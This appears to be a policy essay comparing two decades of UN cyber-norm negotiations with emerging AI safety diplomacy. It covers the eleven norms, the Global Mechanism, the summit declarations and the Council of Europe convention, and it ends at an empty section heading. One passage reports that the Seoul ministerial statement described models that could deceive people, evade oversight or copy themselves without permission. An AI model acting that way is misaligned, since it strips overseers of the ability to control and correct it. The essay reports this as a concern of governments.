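# What two decades of UN cyber-norm diplomacy predict about multilateral AI safety agreements

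## The UN cyber talks and today's AI diplomacy in outline

Since 1998 the member states of the United Nations have negotiated over what governments may do to one another through computer networks. UN documents call this subject the security of information and communications technologies (ICTs), though it is more commonly known as cybersecurity. The talks fall under the First Committee of the General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and international security. They have produced eleven voluntary norms of state behaviour, a series of reports, a directory of emergency contacts and, since March 2026, a permanent forum. A norm here is a shared expectation that states have accepted politically but not in law. The talks have not led to a treaty, and states have carried out cyber operations throughout.

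Governments are now at an early stage of similar talks about artificial intelligence. An AI safety agreement is an undertaking between states, binding or not, meant to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. Most of the forums that might produce one are less than four years old. The cyber talks have run for twenty-eight years and involved many of the same governments, so they may help predict what such an agreement might contain and how long it might take, though how far the comparison holds is a separate question.

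### Russia's proposal and what each camp wanted

Before turning to the UN, Russia sought a joint statement on information security from the Russian and US presidents, according to Tikk-Ringas (2012) in *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunication*. The statement they issued on 2 September 1998 covered the subject far more briefly than the Russian delegation had hoped. Three weeks later, the Russian foreign minister sent the UN Secretary-General a draft resolution proposing an inventory of information technologies, with the aim of preventing military uses comparable to the use of weapons of mass destruction. The version that the General Assembly adopted by consensus that December only asked states to consider the threats and send in their views on what the basic terms meant and whether international principles would be advisable. Consensus at the UN means that a text passes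 without a vote because no participating state formally objects, so a state can let a text through while disliking much of it.

The United States and its allies thought a treaty unnecessary. In their view the law of armed conflict already governed military uses of the technology, and the more pressing danger came from criminals and other non-state attackers. They also wanted "security" to mean the security of networks and equipment, and not of the information passing over them. Tiirmaa-Klaar (2021), in *The Evolution of the UN Group of Governmental Experts on Cyber Issues*, explains the worry behind this: Western governments expected authoritarian states to use an international code to legitimise censorship. (Tiirmaa-Klaar was Estonia's expert in the last of the expert groups, so this is an account from inside the Western camp.)

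Russia and China wanted new rules, negotiated at the UN and preferably binding. Russia's definition of information security covered information itself as well as cables and servers, and Russian submissions listed the "mass manipulation" of a population among the threats. The two governments proposed a code of conduct in 2011, and the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security body that includes both, proposed a revised version in 2015. Their positions were close but not identical. Chinese experts had long objected to any mention of international humanitarian law, the law that limits conduct in war, arguing that citing it would legitimise military uses of cyberspace.

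Most UN members belonged to neither camp. Above all, they wanted a seat in the talks, and after that "capacity-building", the UN's term for training, equipment and money. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* reports that the Arab Group and several developing countries were still pressing for a UN fund in 2025, and were frustrated when the other delegations postponed the decision. These states did not act as a bloc. Brazil sided with Russia and China in the first expert group, but when the talks opened to the wider membership in 2019, Tiirmaa-Klaar heard most of the newcomers insist that they were building on what the earlier groups had agreed and not starting from scratch, which was roughly the Western position.

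### Expert groups, working groups and resolutions

The Secretary-General appoints a Group of Governmental Experts, or GGE, at the General Assembly's request, drawing members from a limited number of countries with attention to geographical balance. The experts meet in private over a year or two and issue a substantive report only if all of them accept it. The term "expert" can mislead, because the members of the first group were officials, mostly from foreign and defence ministries, along with an information security manager from Mexico's federal police.

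An Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) is open to any UN member state. The two on cybersecurity also worked by consensus, so in principle any of the 193 member states could block a text. States made a large number of statements in these groups. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026) draws on 3,210 from the second group alone.

Neither kind of group can commit the UN membership. A group's report goes to the General Assembly, which can welcome or endorse it in a resolution. Unlike the groups, the Assembly can vote, so a resolution can pass over a minority's objections. But the UN Charter lets the Assembly do little more than make recommendations about how states behave. Its real power is over the UN's own affairs, such as budgets and the creation of new bodies. A resolution can therefore set up a permanent cyber forum but cannot oblige governments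 to obey the norms discussed there.

The eleven norms in the 2015 expert report are non-binding. The Assembly unanimously called on states to be guided by the report, but no parliament ratified the norms, and a state does not break the law merely by ignoring one. No court can rule on a norm by itself. Other governments can publicly name a state that violates a norm and respond with steps that were already open to them, such as expelling diplomats. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, counts the opportunity to "call out violations" among the main uses of the new permanent forum. However, some sentences in the UN reports restate obligations that bind states regardless, for example that a state is responsible for internationally wrongful acts attributable to it. The same cyber operation can therefore violate a voluntary norm and, separately, breach binding law.

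### Six expert groups and two working groups

Dominioni and Persi Paoli count consensus reports from four of the six GGEs and from both OEWGs. The membership figures for the earlier groups come from a UN fact sheet, *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications* (2019).

| Group | Years | Members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First GGE | 2004–05 | 15 | No consensus |
| Second GGE | 2009–10 | 15 | Short report recommending further talks on norms and risk reduction |
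| Third GGE | 2012–13 | 15 | International law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to states' use of ICTs |
| Fourth GGE | 2014–15 | 20 | The eleven norms |
| Fifth GGE | 2016–17 | 25 | No consensus, with international law among the points in dispute |
| Sixth GGE | 2019–21 | 25 | Guidance on how to carry out the eleven norms |
| First OEWG | 2019–21 | All UN members | Reaffirmed the earlier results; added principles for capacity-building |
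| Second OEWG | 2021–25 | All UN members | Directory of contacts; agreement on a permanent forum |

Accounts differ on why the first GGE failed. The Secretary-General cited only "the complexity of the issues involved" in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2005). The group's chairman, the Russian diplomat Andrey Krutskikh, complained of too little time and told the First Committee that even with translation the members "spoke different languages". Tikk-Ringas reports his account that Russia, China, Brazil and Belarus wanted a new international regime, while the Americans and Europeans refused any reference to disarmament. A. A. Streltsov, a member of the Russian delegation, wrote in *ICTs and International Security* (2007), a collection from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, that the main obstacle was the question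 of whether existing international law was enough to regulate the hostile use of ICTs for political and military ends. Tiirmaa-Klaar wrote in 2021 that the group failed because the five permanent members of the Security Council were unwilling to agree on a direction for the report and few other countries yet cared about the subject.

These explanations are mostly compatible. Krutskikh and Streltsov, who were both at the talks, each mention the dispute over law, which recurred in 2017. But both were on the Russian side, whose case was that existing law fell short, so their emphasis on the dispute probably needs some discounting.

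The mood worsened from 2005 to 2008, when the United States was the only country to vote against Russia's annual resolution on the subject and Russia collected thirty co-sponsors. In 2007, after Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial, several waves of traffic swamped the websites of its banks, media and government over about three weeks. Similar attacks hit Georgia during its war with Russia the following year. After these attacks, ministries that had left cybersecurity to their IT departments began to treat it as foreign policy, and the Obama administration took a more cooperative line than its predecessor. The second GGE agreed on a report, though a thin one. Tiirmaa-Klaar relays a story that the group dropped a longer draft at the last minute.

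The next two reports, in 2013 and 2015, contain most of what people now mean by the UN's "framework" for responsible state behaviour. After the fifth GGE broke down in 2017, the United States and Russia each took a resolution to the General Assembly in 2018, and both passed. One created the sixth GGE and the other the first OEWG, and the two groups ran side by side until each reached consensus in 2021.

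After that, the second OEWG had no rival process. Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador, chaired all eleven of its week-long sessions. He had states adopt a progress report every year, each building on the last, so that comparatively little remained in dispute by the end. States adopted the final report on 11 July 2025.

Tiirmaa-Klaar generalises that the GGEs succeeded when tension between the leading powers was fairly low, or when those powers had some other common interest in agreement. The second condition makes the claim hard to test. The second OEWG, which came later, fits the first condition poorly because it reached consensus on four reports between 2022 and 2025, while Russia was at war in Ukraine.

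### The Global Mechanism

The final report, published as the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025), contains much of the design of the permanent forum, commonly called the Global Mechanism. The General Assembly adopted resolution 80/16 without a vote on 1 December 2025. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the Assembly used the resolution to endorse both the report and the plans for the forum.

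The Mechanism is open to every UN member, reports to the First Committee and runs in five-year cycles. In each of the first four years, it meets for two weeks. One week is a plenary, a formal session of all members, whose agenda covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures (steps such as hotlines that lower the risk of one state misreading another) and capacity-building. The other week is for two "dedicated thematic groups", one on specific security challenges and one on capacity-building. In the fifth year, a review conference decides, among other things, the number of thematic groups and what they cover. Meyer gives 2031 as the provisional date of the first review conference.

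The number and subjects of the groups were a compromise between the proposals described in interface's *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*. Russia favoured one group for each of the five agenda items. The European Union and its partners proposed three groups, on resilience, cooperation over incidents and stability, each cutting across the agenda. The African Group preferred groups on a few selected items, partly because three groups would be easier to staff. The first group ended up covering roughly all three European themes, and the second covers capacity-building.

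The division of powers between the thematic groups and the plenary matters more than the groups' themes. The groups can draft recommendations but not adopt them, because they meet partly online and UN practice treats such hybrid meetings as informal. Only the plenary can adopt recommendations, and it decides by consensus. The two groups also share one week a year, which is not much time for the detailed work they are supposed to do.

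The Mechanism held its organisational session on 30 and 31 March 2026 and its first plenary from 20 to 24 July, with Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, as chair. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* reports that the plenary adopted its agenda without objection. López named Australia and Egypt to run the first thematic group, which will start with new threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands to run the second. Most delegations welcomed the choices, but a few argued that only the full membership could make such appointments. The groups will first meet from 7 to 11 December 2026.

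### AI forums as of December 2026

AI has no equivalent of the First Committee track. Several forums have grown up within about four years, with different memberships and different subjects.

The UN has two new bodies on AI. One is a meeting that the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes as open to all governments and to "stakeholders", the UN's word for non-state participants such as companies, universities and campaign groups. López co-chairs it with Estonia's ambassador, and so has a leading role in both the cyber and the AI talks. The other is a scientific panel on AI. IISD, which reports on UN negotiations, says member states have welcomed the creation of both.

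In 2025, the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI. Russia and the United States both voted against.

| Forum | Who takes part | Start | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits (Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris, New Delhi) | Invited governments, companies and researchers | November 2023 | Voluntary declarations and company pledges |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members and stakeholders | First held July 2026, Geneva | Discussion and exchange of practice |
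| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Experts serving in a personal capacity | Assembly resolution of August 2025 | Scientific assessments |
| REAIM summits on military AI | Invited governments, companies and researchers | February 2023, The Hague | Voluntary declarations |
| UN exchanges on military AI | UN members | Assembly resolution of 2025 | Informal exchange of views |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | States that choose to join, from Europe and beyond | Open for signature since September 2024 | A treaty that binds the states that ratify it |
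| World AI Cooperation Organization | China, with other states invited to join | Chinese proposal of July 2025 | Planned cooperation on AI development and governance |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | First talks May 2024, Geneva | Closed bilateral talks |

The cyber and AI talks already overlap. At the July 2026 cyber plenary, delegations including France, Japan and Brazil said that AI speeds up attacks and puts them within reach of weaker attackers. According to UNIDIR's summary, there were also requests that the Global Mechanism not duplicate AI governance discussions elsewhere in the UN.

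## What states agreed in cyberspace and what they left out

The eleven norms of 2015 are still the only norms for cyberspace that states have agreed on at the UN. They fill little more than a page, and much of the text can be read in more than one way. They also leave out several of the hardest subjects. These ambiguities and omissions help explain how the United States, Russia and China could all accept them.

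### Norms, principles, rules and standards

The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) says that norms reflect the international community's expectations, set standards of responsible behaviour, and let governments assess one another's activities and intentions. It adds that norms "do not seek to limit or prohibit action" that international law allows. Read literally, this means that a government that considers an operation lawful can also consider it compatible with the norms the experts drafted.

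A hospital's computer network can illustrate the differences between a principle, a norm, a legal rule and a technical standard. The principle that states should respect one another's sovereignty is too general to settle by itself what a foreign government may do to the hospital's computers. A norm is more specific, for example that a state should not knock the hospital offline. International humanitarian law protects hospitals in wartime. That protection is a legal rule, and a state that breaks it owes reparation whatever it thinks of UN reports on cyberspace. A technical standard is a specification for engineers, such as one for encrypting the hospital's records, and does not concern relations between governments.

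UN documents combine the first three under the heading "norms, rules and principles". Kastelic (2026), in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, traces the confusion to a change of agenda. The third GGE discussed norms and international law as one item. The fourth gave international law its own item but kept the word "rules" in the title of the original one. As a result, delegations to the second OEWG were still arguing for binding rules under an item about voluntary norms.

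### Three restraints and eight duties

Devanny (2025), in *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?*, counts three prohibitions among the eleven norms. The other eight mostly describe actions states should take.

| Norm | What it asks of a state |
|---|---|
| **Restraints** | |
| (c) | Do not knowingly let others use your territory for internationally wrongful acts |
| (f) | Do not damage or impair critical infrastructure that serves the public |
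| (k) | Do not harm another state's computer emergency teams, or use your own to attack |
| **Duties** | |
| (a) | Cooperate to increase stability and prevent harmful practices |
| (b) | Weigh all relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to identify the attacker |
| (d) | Consider how best to exchange information and prosecute terrorist and criminal use |
| (e) | Respect UN resolutions on human rights online and on privacy |
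| (g) | Protect your own critical infrastructure |
| (h) | Respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack |
| (i) | Take reasonable steps to secure supply chains, and seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools |
| (j) | Encourage the reporting of software vulnerabilities and share remedies |

The duties are mild, with verbs such as "consider", "encourage" and "seek to prevent". States should also protect their own infrastructure, but most governments would want to do that without a UN report. The experts also accepted that developing countries might be unable to carry out the norms until they had more capacity.

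The restraints are firmer, but two of them leave a good deal of room for interpretation. Under norm (c), governments should not "knowingly allow" anyone to use their territory for "internationally wrongful acts". "Knowingly" could mean that officials had the information, or that they would have had it if they had looked. In law, moreover, an internationally wrongful act is something a state does, so a criminal gang that extorts money from foreign hospitals does not commit one unless a government is behind it. Read strictly, the norm leaves out most ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), yet in the second OEWG France and Switzerland treated it as a tool against ransomware. States also disagree about the norm's legal status. Kastelic records that the Netherlands, the European Union and Iran argued that it reflects a legal obligation, while Israel and Portugal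 argued that it is a voluntary expectation.

Norm (f) covers activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs" its service to the public. The experts did not define critical infrastructure but invited each state to share its own view of what counts. Delegations have since argued for including health services, elections, civil aviation and the technical core of the internet. The norm also applies only to activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", and states dispute what those obligations are in cyberspace.

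Norm (f) also may not cover a state that hides malware in a foreign power grid for possible use in a later war, because the malware has arguably not damaged or impaired anything yet. In RUSI's *UN Norms* (2026), James Lewis, who represented UNIDIR as a consultant to the 2015 group, suggests a new norm against this practice, known as pre-positioning. His suggestion would make little sense if norm (f) already clearly covered it.

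States now dispute even norm (b), the duty to weigh all relevant information. Russia argued in the second OEWG that accusations must rest on "undisputable technical facts". Other governments answered that each state has a sovereign right to decide for itself who attacked it.

### How rivals could accept the same text

The 2015 report needed the agreement of experts from twenty states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, and they reached it partly by leaving issues out. Lewis writes that if the main problems of cybersecurity are crime, espionage and warfare, the UN groups did not address them.

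The groups left these subjects out for different reasons. Cybercrime belonged to another UN office and now has its own convention. UN negotiations routinely exclude espionage because the major powers refuse to discuss it. The groups set aside privacy and data protection because they did not consider them matters of international security, although norm (e) cites General Assembly resolutions on privacy. They dealt with offensive operations only in general terms because, in Lewis's words, "no major power is willing to renounce offensive cyber operations". In the 2015 report's section on threats, the experts wrote that a number of states were developing military capabilities and that the use of ICTs in future conflicts was becoming more likely, but the eleven norms include no limit on those capabilities.

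When the experts could not avoid a subject, they looked for wording that each side could accept. Russia and China objected to any direct reference to the law of armed conflict, so the experts listed four principles from that law (humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction) without mentioning their source. They put the list in the section on international law, not among the norms, and added the words "where applicable". Western diplomats could take this as confirmation that humanitarian law applies online, while Russian or Chinese diplomats could reply that the text did not specify when it applies. Lewis adds that some Western governments did not mind the impasse, because it left their own operations unconstrained.

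The evidence of intent is good for the omissions and for the passage on armed conflict, where Lewis was a close observer. It is weaker for a word like "knowingly", because the experts met in private and may have just borrowed a familiar legal phrase. Still, states have had a decade to settle what norm (c) requires and have not done so.

### Hollow text or useful reference

Devanny accepts that states could agree on the norms, but thinks this is what is wrong with them. He writes that they are at best obvious statements of prudent behaviour, and that at worst states flout them so routinely as to undermine confidence in the whole exercise. He also doubts that whole governments ever agreed to them, because diplomats negotiated the norms while military and intelligence agencies in the same capitals went on protecting their freedom to operate. If he is right, a precise ban on espionage would have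 faced opponents inside every major government as well as among the other states negotiating in New York.

Louise Marie Hurel takes a more favourable view in RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, a collection by experts who followed the second OEWG. She argues that UN diplomacy works by building up a system of references. Once all states have accepted a phrase, later resolutions repeat it and governments can cite it against one another. France referred to violations of the norms in its first public attribution of a cyberattack, and Czechia has done the same. Hurel also notes that after ransomware crippled Costa Rican ministries in 2022, states recognised the threat as a matter of international peace and security by including it in the OEWG's 2023 progress report.

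Her examples show that governments use the text, but not that any accused government changed course, and Devanny doubts that the embarrassment of public attribution restrains anyone. The norms are also more useful when they are precise, because an accuser needs wording that the accused cannot easily evade. Norm (f) offers such wording against a state that shuts down a power station in peacetime, but is much weaker against a state whose malware lies dormant inside one. So the loose drafting that made the norms easier to accept in 2015 also makes some of them harder to invoke now. The case for a modest first text is strongest if states later tighten it.

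### No twelfth norm

States have had the opportunity to agree on new norms. The 2015 experts expected that "additional norms could be developed over time", and the General Assembly told the second OEWG to treat developing norms as a priority. Delegations made more than 800 interventions on the subject. Kastelic lists over thirty proposals for new norms from seven states, but none gained consensus.

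Some of the failed proposals were plainly aimed at the United States. Russia wanted a norm against countries that "dominate the sphere of Information Technology" using that position to deprive others of control over their technology, and another against unsubstantiated accusations followed by sanctions. China proposed a commitment not to spread offensive cyber technology. Other proposals that failed had no such obvious target. South Africa asked for a norm on AI-powered attacks and attacks on AI systems, and El Salvador asked for better protection of researchers who break into systems in good faith to find their weaknesses.

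The usual objection to new norms was that states should first carry out the ones they had. Allison Pytlak, writing in the same RUSI collection as Hurel, observes that many supporters of new norms also wanted a binding treaty, so opponents of a treaty had a tactical reason to be wary of reopening the list. Proposals from outside the UN process did no better, and Lewis dismisses those of a Dutch-funded commission as marginal or redundant.

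The final report of July 2025 repeated that new norms could be developed over time but added none. States also did not adopt the chair's voluntary checklist for carrying out the existing norms, even though its steps included things as modest as acknowledging receipt of a message. According to Pytlak, they left it out as part of a compromise over the language on new norms.

### The AI declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

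AI diplomacy began with a text more alarming than any produced by cyber diplomacy. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, twenty-eight countries and the European Union recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They referred to misuse in biotechnology and cybersecurity, and to problems of keeping AI under human control. The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, but not Russia.

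The signatories' commitments were much vaguer. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on these risks, and "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" appears five times in the short declaration. Its definition of "frontier" AI is also loose. It covers general-purpose models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models", without specifying whether "today" means November 2023 or moves with the technology. The declaration does not address military use or oblige any government or company to slow down.

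Six months later, two groups of governments signed separate texts in Seoul. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union as signatories. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed a longer ministerial statement. Mexico and New Zealand joined this group, but China, Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, did not. MLex (2024) reported that China attended the ministerial session but did not join the agreements.

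The ministerial statement is more specific about danger than the other summit texts. Ministers described models that could help non-state actors build chemical or biological weapons, and models that could deceive people, evade oversight or copy themselves without permission. They planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. But their concern about weapons was with non-state actors, not governments. They also accepted a role in setting up risk management frameworks only for "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, a phrase that does not obviously cover a model built for an intelligence agency or one that a company keeps for internal use.

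The closest thing to a limit on AI development at the Seoul summit came from companies. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, they promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. The governments' declaration only "notes" that pledge.

The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, issued at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, carries a note that it "relates to civil applications and use of AI only", in line with the approach of previous summits. The Bletchley and Seoul texts had not stated this limit, and the note is good evidence that they left out military AI deliberately. A separate Paris statement affirmed the need for human oversight in warfare. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign either statement, according to *World Powers Move to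 Lighten AI Regulation*.

Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the main statement, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that China, France and India were among them. The American objections reportedly concerned multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. The British government complained, among other things, that the statement did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". If that was its real reason for refusing to sign, it complicates the lesson from cyberspace, because an omission led Britain to reject the text.

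Nearly everyone rejoined at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists ninety countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development as endorsing the declaration. The countries include the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Israel and Iran. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the text, while "voluntary" appears ten times. Participants agreed that understanding "potential security aspects" of AI remained important, and took note of a series of platforms, playbooks and principles for spreading the technology's benefits. The location may explain some of this. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) points out that the summit was the first of the series in the Global South, where access to AI is a pressing concern.

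| Text | Who signed | US | China | Severe risks | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Recognised as potentially catastrophic | Not mentioned |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Described in detail, with thresholds planned | Not mentioned |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries and blocs | No | Yes | No thresholds set | Expressly excluded |
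| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The most specific text had the fewest signatories and the broadest contained the least about danger, which closely resembles the cyber pattern. But there are only four texts, and the correlation is imperfect, since the United States and China both signed at Bletchley. The change of US administration in January 2025 may explain why risk disappeared from the later texts better than the number of signatories does. The new vice-president, JD Vance, warned the Paris summit that too much regulation could kill the AI industry.

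A government that dislikes an AI summit declaration can decline to endorse it without stopping the others, whereas in the UN cyber expert groups one refusal could block the report. Summit hosts can therefore choose a stronger text that fewer governments endorse, as at Seoul. The later New Delhi declaration had more endorsements.

### A binding treaty with exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in 2024. *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on the subject, though with limited endorsement so far. Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU signed on the day it opened for signature, 5 September 2024. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. China and Russia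 have not signed.

The convention requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 then narrows what it covers:

- National defence falls outside the convention altogether.
- A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, provided that they respect international law and the party's democratic institutions.
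- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- For private companies, each party may apply the convention's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures".

A company training an unreleased frontier model would therefore usually fall under the research exemption, and a defence ministry doing the same would be outside the convention altogether. The summit declarations omit much the same subjects. Treaty negotiators have to write these exclusions down because the treaty's obligations might otherwise bind states in those areas, whereas a voluntary declaration can simply leave them unmentioned.

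### Forecast: the next widely signed AI text

There is about a 90 per cent chance that the next AI declaration or agreement endorsed by the United States, China and at least sixty other governments will contain no commitment to restrict military or intelligence uses of AI and set no threshold of capability or computing power past which a developer must stop or wait. A single undertaking of either kind, even a voluntary one, would prove the forecast wrong, but a paragraph that only expresses concern or refers the matter to another forum would not. If no such declaration or agreement appears by the end of 2028, the forecast will be untested. The chance that the signatories will mention catastrophic risk again is closer to even. They did so at Bletchley, when it committed them to very little.

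## Why the agreed cyber norms were weakly implemented

Critics who call the eleven norms weakly implemented can mean that capable states breach them, that governments endorse them but never turn them into laws, agencies or procedures, or that governments cannot settle whether anyone broke a norm because either the culprit or the wording is uncertain. These failings have different causes. Training can help a ministry that has no cyber staff, but it will not get an intelligence service to give up its access to a foreign power grid.

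### Two attacks and an intrusion

On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on states to be guided by the new norms. The same day, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. They had broken into the companies' office networks months earlier with infected email attachments and stolen the passwords that staff used to control the grid remotely. They then opened circuit breakers, wiped computers and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the outage. Engineers had to drive to the substations and close the breakers by hand, which took up to six hours.

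The cyberattack that caused a blackout in Ukraine in December 2015 was one of the clearest cases for norm (f), which is against damaging or impairing infrastructure that serves the public. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days, and Russia denied it. Western governments took much longer to assign blame. A US technical team published an account of the attack in February 2016 without naming a culprit. Britain publicly blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, in February 2020. The EU sanctioned the GRU unit involved in July 2020, and US prosecutors charged six of its officers that October but had no means of arresting them. By then the unit had caused a second, shorter blackout in Kyiv, in December 2016. In April 2022, Ukrainian defenders stopped another attempt on the grid.

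The NotPetya attack began in June 2017, days after the fifth GGE broke down. The attackers hid malicious code in an update to M.E.Doc, tax software that many Ukrainian firms used. The code imitated ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. It spread from Ukraine to the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and many others, and a White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion. The attack was again relevant to norm (f), and also to norm (i), on supply chain integrity.

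This time the accusation came within eight months. On 15 February 2018, the United Kingdom and the United States blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, and Australia, Canada, Denmark and other allies joined them. The US Treasury imposed sanctions a month later. The EU's sanctions and the American indictment of 2020 covered NotPetya as well as the hacking of the power grid.

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that broke into American infrastructure but is not known to have shut any of it down. In May 2023, Microsoft and the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand attributed the intrusions to a Chinese state-sponsored group. In February 2024, the same governments warned that the group, which had kept access to some networks for at least five years, was positioning itself to disrupt communications, energy, transport and water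 systems during a crisis. By then, the FBI had removed the group's malware from hundreds of hijacked home and office routers. China's government denied involvement, and a Chinese state agency published reports calling Volt Typhoon an American invention. However, the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly linked the intrusions to US support for Taiwan at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024.

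These three cases are among the best documented, not a representative sample, so they cannot show how often states breach the norms. If a government called off an operation because of the norms, the public would probably never find out. The cases do show that two permanent members of the Security Council, whose experts had accepted the 2015 text, either broke norm (f) or prepared to. Devanny judges that pre-positioning was a worse problem in 2025 than when states agreed to the norm.

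### What governments have published about carrying out the norms

The 2021 reports recommended that governments review what they had done. UNIDIR built an online survey for this purpose, in which each state lists the measures it has taken and the gaps in its capacity. Governments can publish their answers or keep them private. Kastelic records support for the survey from every region, and South Korea and Ghana said it had helped them make policy. But Pawlak (2026), in *A UN Effect?*, found that Czechia was the only UN member to have published its responses.

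A few governments have instead published papers that link domestic measures to particular norms. Pawlak names Australia, Canada, Russia, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Russia's inclusion is a reason not to treat these papers as evidence of restraint. Russia's review compares its legislation with the norms, but a country can have laws that fit the norms while its military intelligence service attacks a neighbour's power grid.

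More governments have published their views on how international law applies in cyberspace. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, trace how successive UN groups encouraged this. In September 2025, Agnes Kasper of NATO's cyber defence centre told a Council of Europe committee that thirty-five national positions and two collective ones together covered more than a hundred states. In July 2026, the EU (2026) cited the total of more than a hundred states as a sign that understanding was growing.

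| Evidence of uptake | States | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Published answers to the UNIDIR survey | 1 | Pawlak |
| Papers linking national measures to particular norms | 5 | Pawlak |
| National position on international law | 35 | Council of Europe |
| Covered by a national or collective legal position | Over 100 | Council of Europe |

The last figure makes the record look better than it is. Around two-thirds of those states have no position of their own and are included only because the African Union or the EU adopted one. A legal position also explains only how a government reads the law, not whether it has protected a hospital or answered a neighbour's request for help. Kasper's slides list reasons for holding back, including a lack of capacity or political will and a wish to keep operational flexibility.

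Published papers also understate uptake because governments often act in line with a norm without mentioning it. Pawlak found fifty-five EU measures that match the norms, including cybersecurity rules for critical infrastructure, but few of them refer to the UN. The measures match the norms that call for action better than those that call for restraint. They show that the EU behaves as several norms recommend, but not that the norms caused it to, since the EU had its own reasons to protect its power stations. In July 2026, the EU gave the Global Mechanism a norm-by-norm account of its measures, explicitly linking them to the norms after they had been adopted.

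The voluntary checklist of practical actions was supposed to make the norms easier to implement. States asked the OEWG's chair for a draft in 2023, and he attached one to the 2024 progress report, with national and international steps for each norm. One suggested step for norm (c) is for governments to use the UN directory of contacts when an attack comes from another state's territory. Singapore, Malaysia, Australia and Ireland spoke in favour of the checklist. Kastelic lists Egypt, the United States and Russia among those with reservations, and Cuba and Iran as opponents. Pawlak reports that Russia, Iran and Cuba thought the talks focused too much on implementation and too little on new and binding rules.

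The final report of the UN OEWG (2025) left the checklist for the Global Mechanism to discuss and update "with a view to its finalization". The EU raised it again in 2026, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. The ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations published their own checklist in February 2025, so the content was not too difficult to agree on, at least for a smaller group that was not arguing over a treaty.

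### Disputes over whether a norm was broken

Volt Typhoon falls into the gap that norm (f) leaves for pre-positioning, so the accused could accept every technical finding and still deny that anyone had broken the norm. There is also some doubt about whether NotPetya broke it, because the norm refers to intentional damage and the attackers may have intended to hurt only Ukraine. However, anyone who releases self-spreading software should expect it to reach beyond the target.

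Proxies add another difficulty, because norm (c) depends on what a government knew about activity on its territory. The Strategist's *Australia and partners need a new and imaginative agenda for UN cyber* reports that the 2025 report omitted a draft paragraph suggesting that states are responsible for proxies operating from their territory. According to the article, China resisted such accountability, with support from many Global South delegations.

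Governments also disagree about how to establish who carried out an attack. In the second OEWG, Cuba, China and Pakistan proposed an impartial international body to attribute attacks. Vietnam suggested agreed technical standards, and Iran wanted new legal rules. Other governments preferred that each state make its own attributions. The 2021 expert report had already concluded that accusations against states should be substantiated, but not how much evidence was enough or who should see it. The 2025 final report does not record the discussion of attribution.

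A denial alone does not make an attribution doubtful. The case against the GRU over NotPetya rests on the findings of several governments and a detailed indictment, and Russia has not offered a credible alternative culprit. But many governments outside the Western alliances have declined to take sides, which is reasonable when they cannot check the evidence.

### Why breaking the norms is easy and carrying them out is slow

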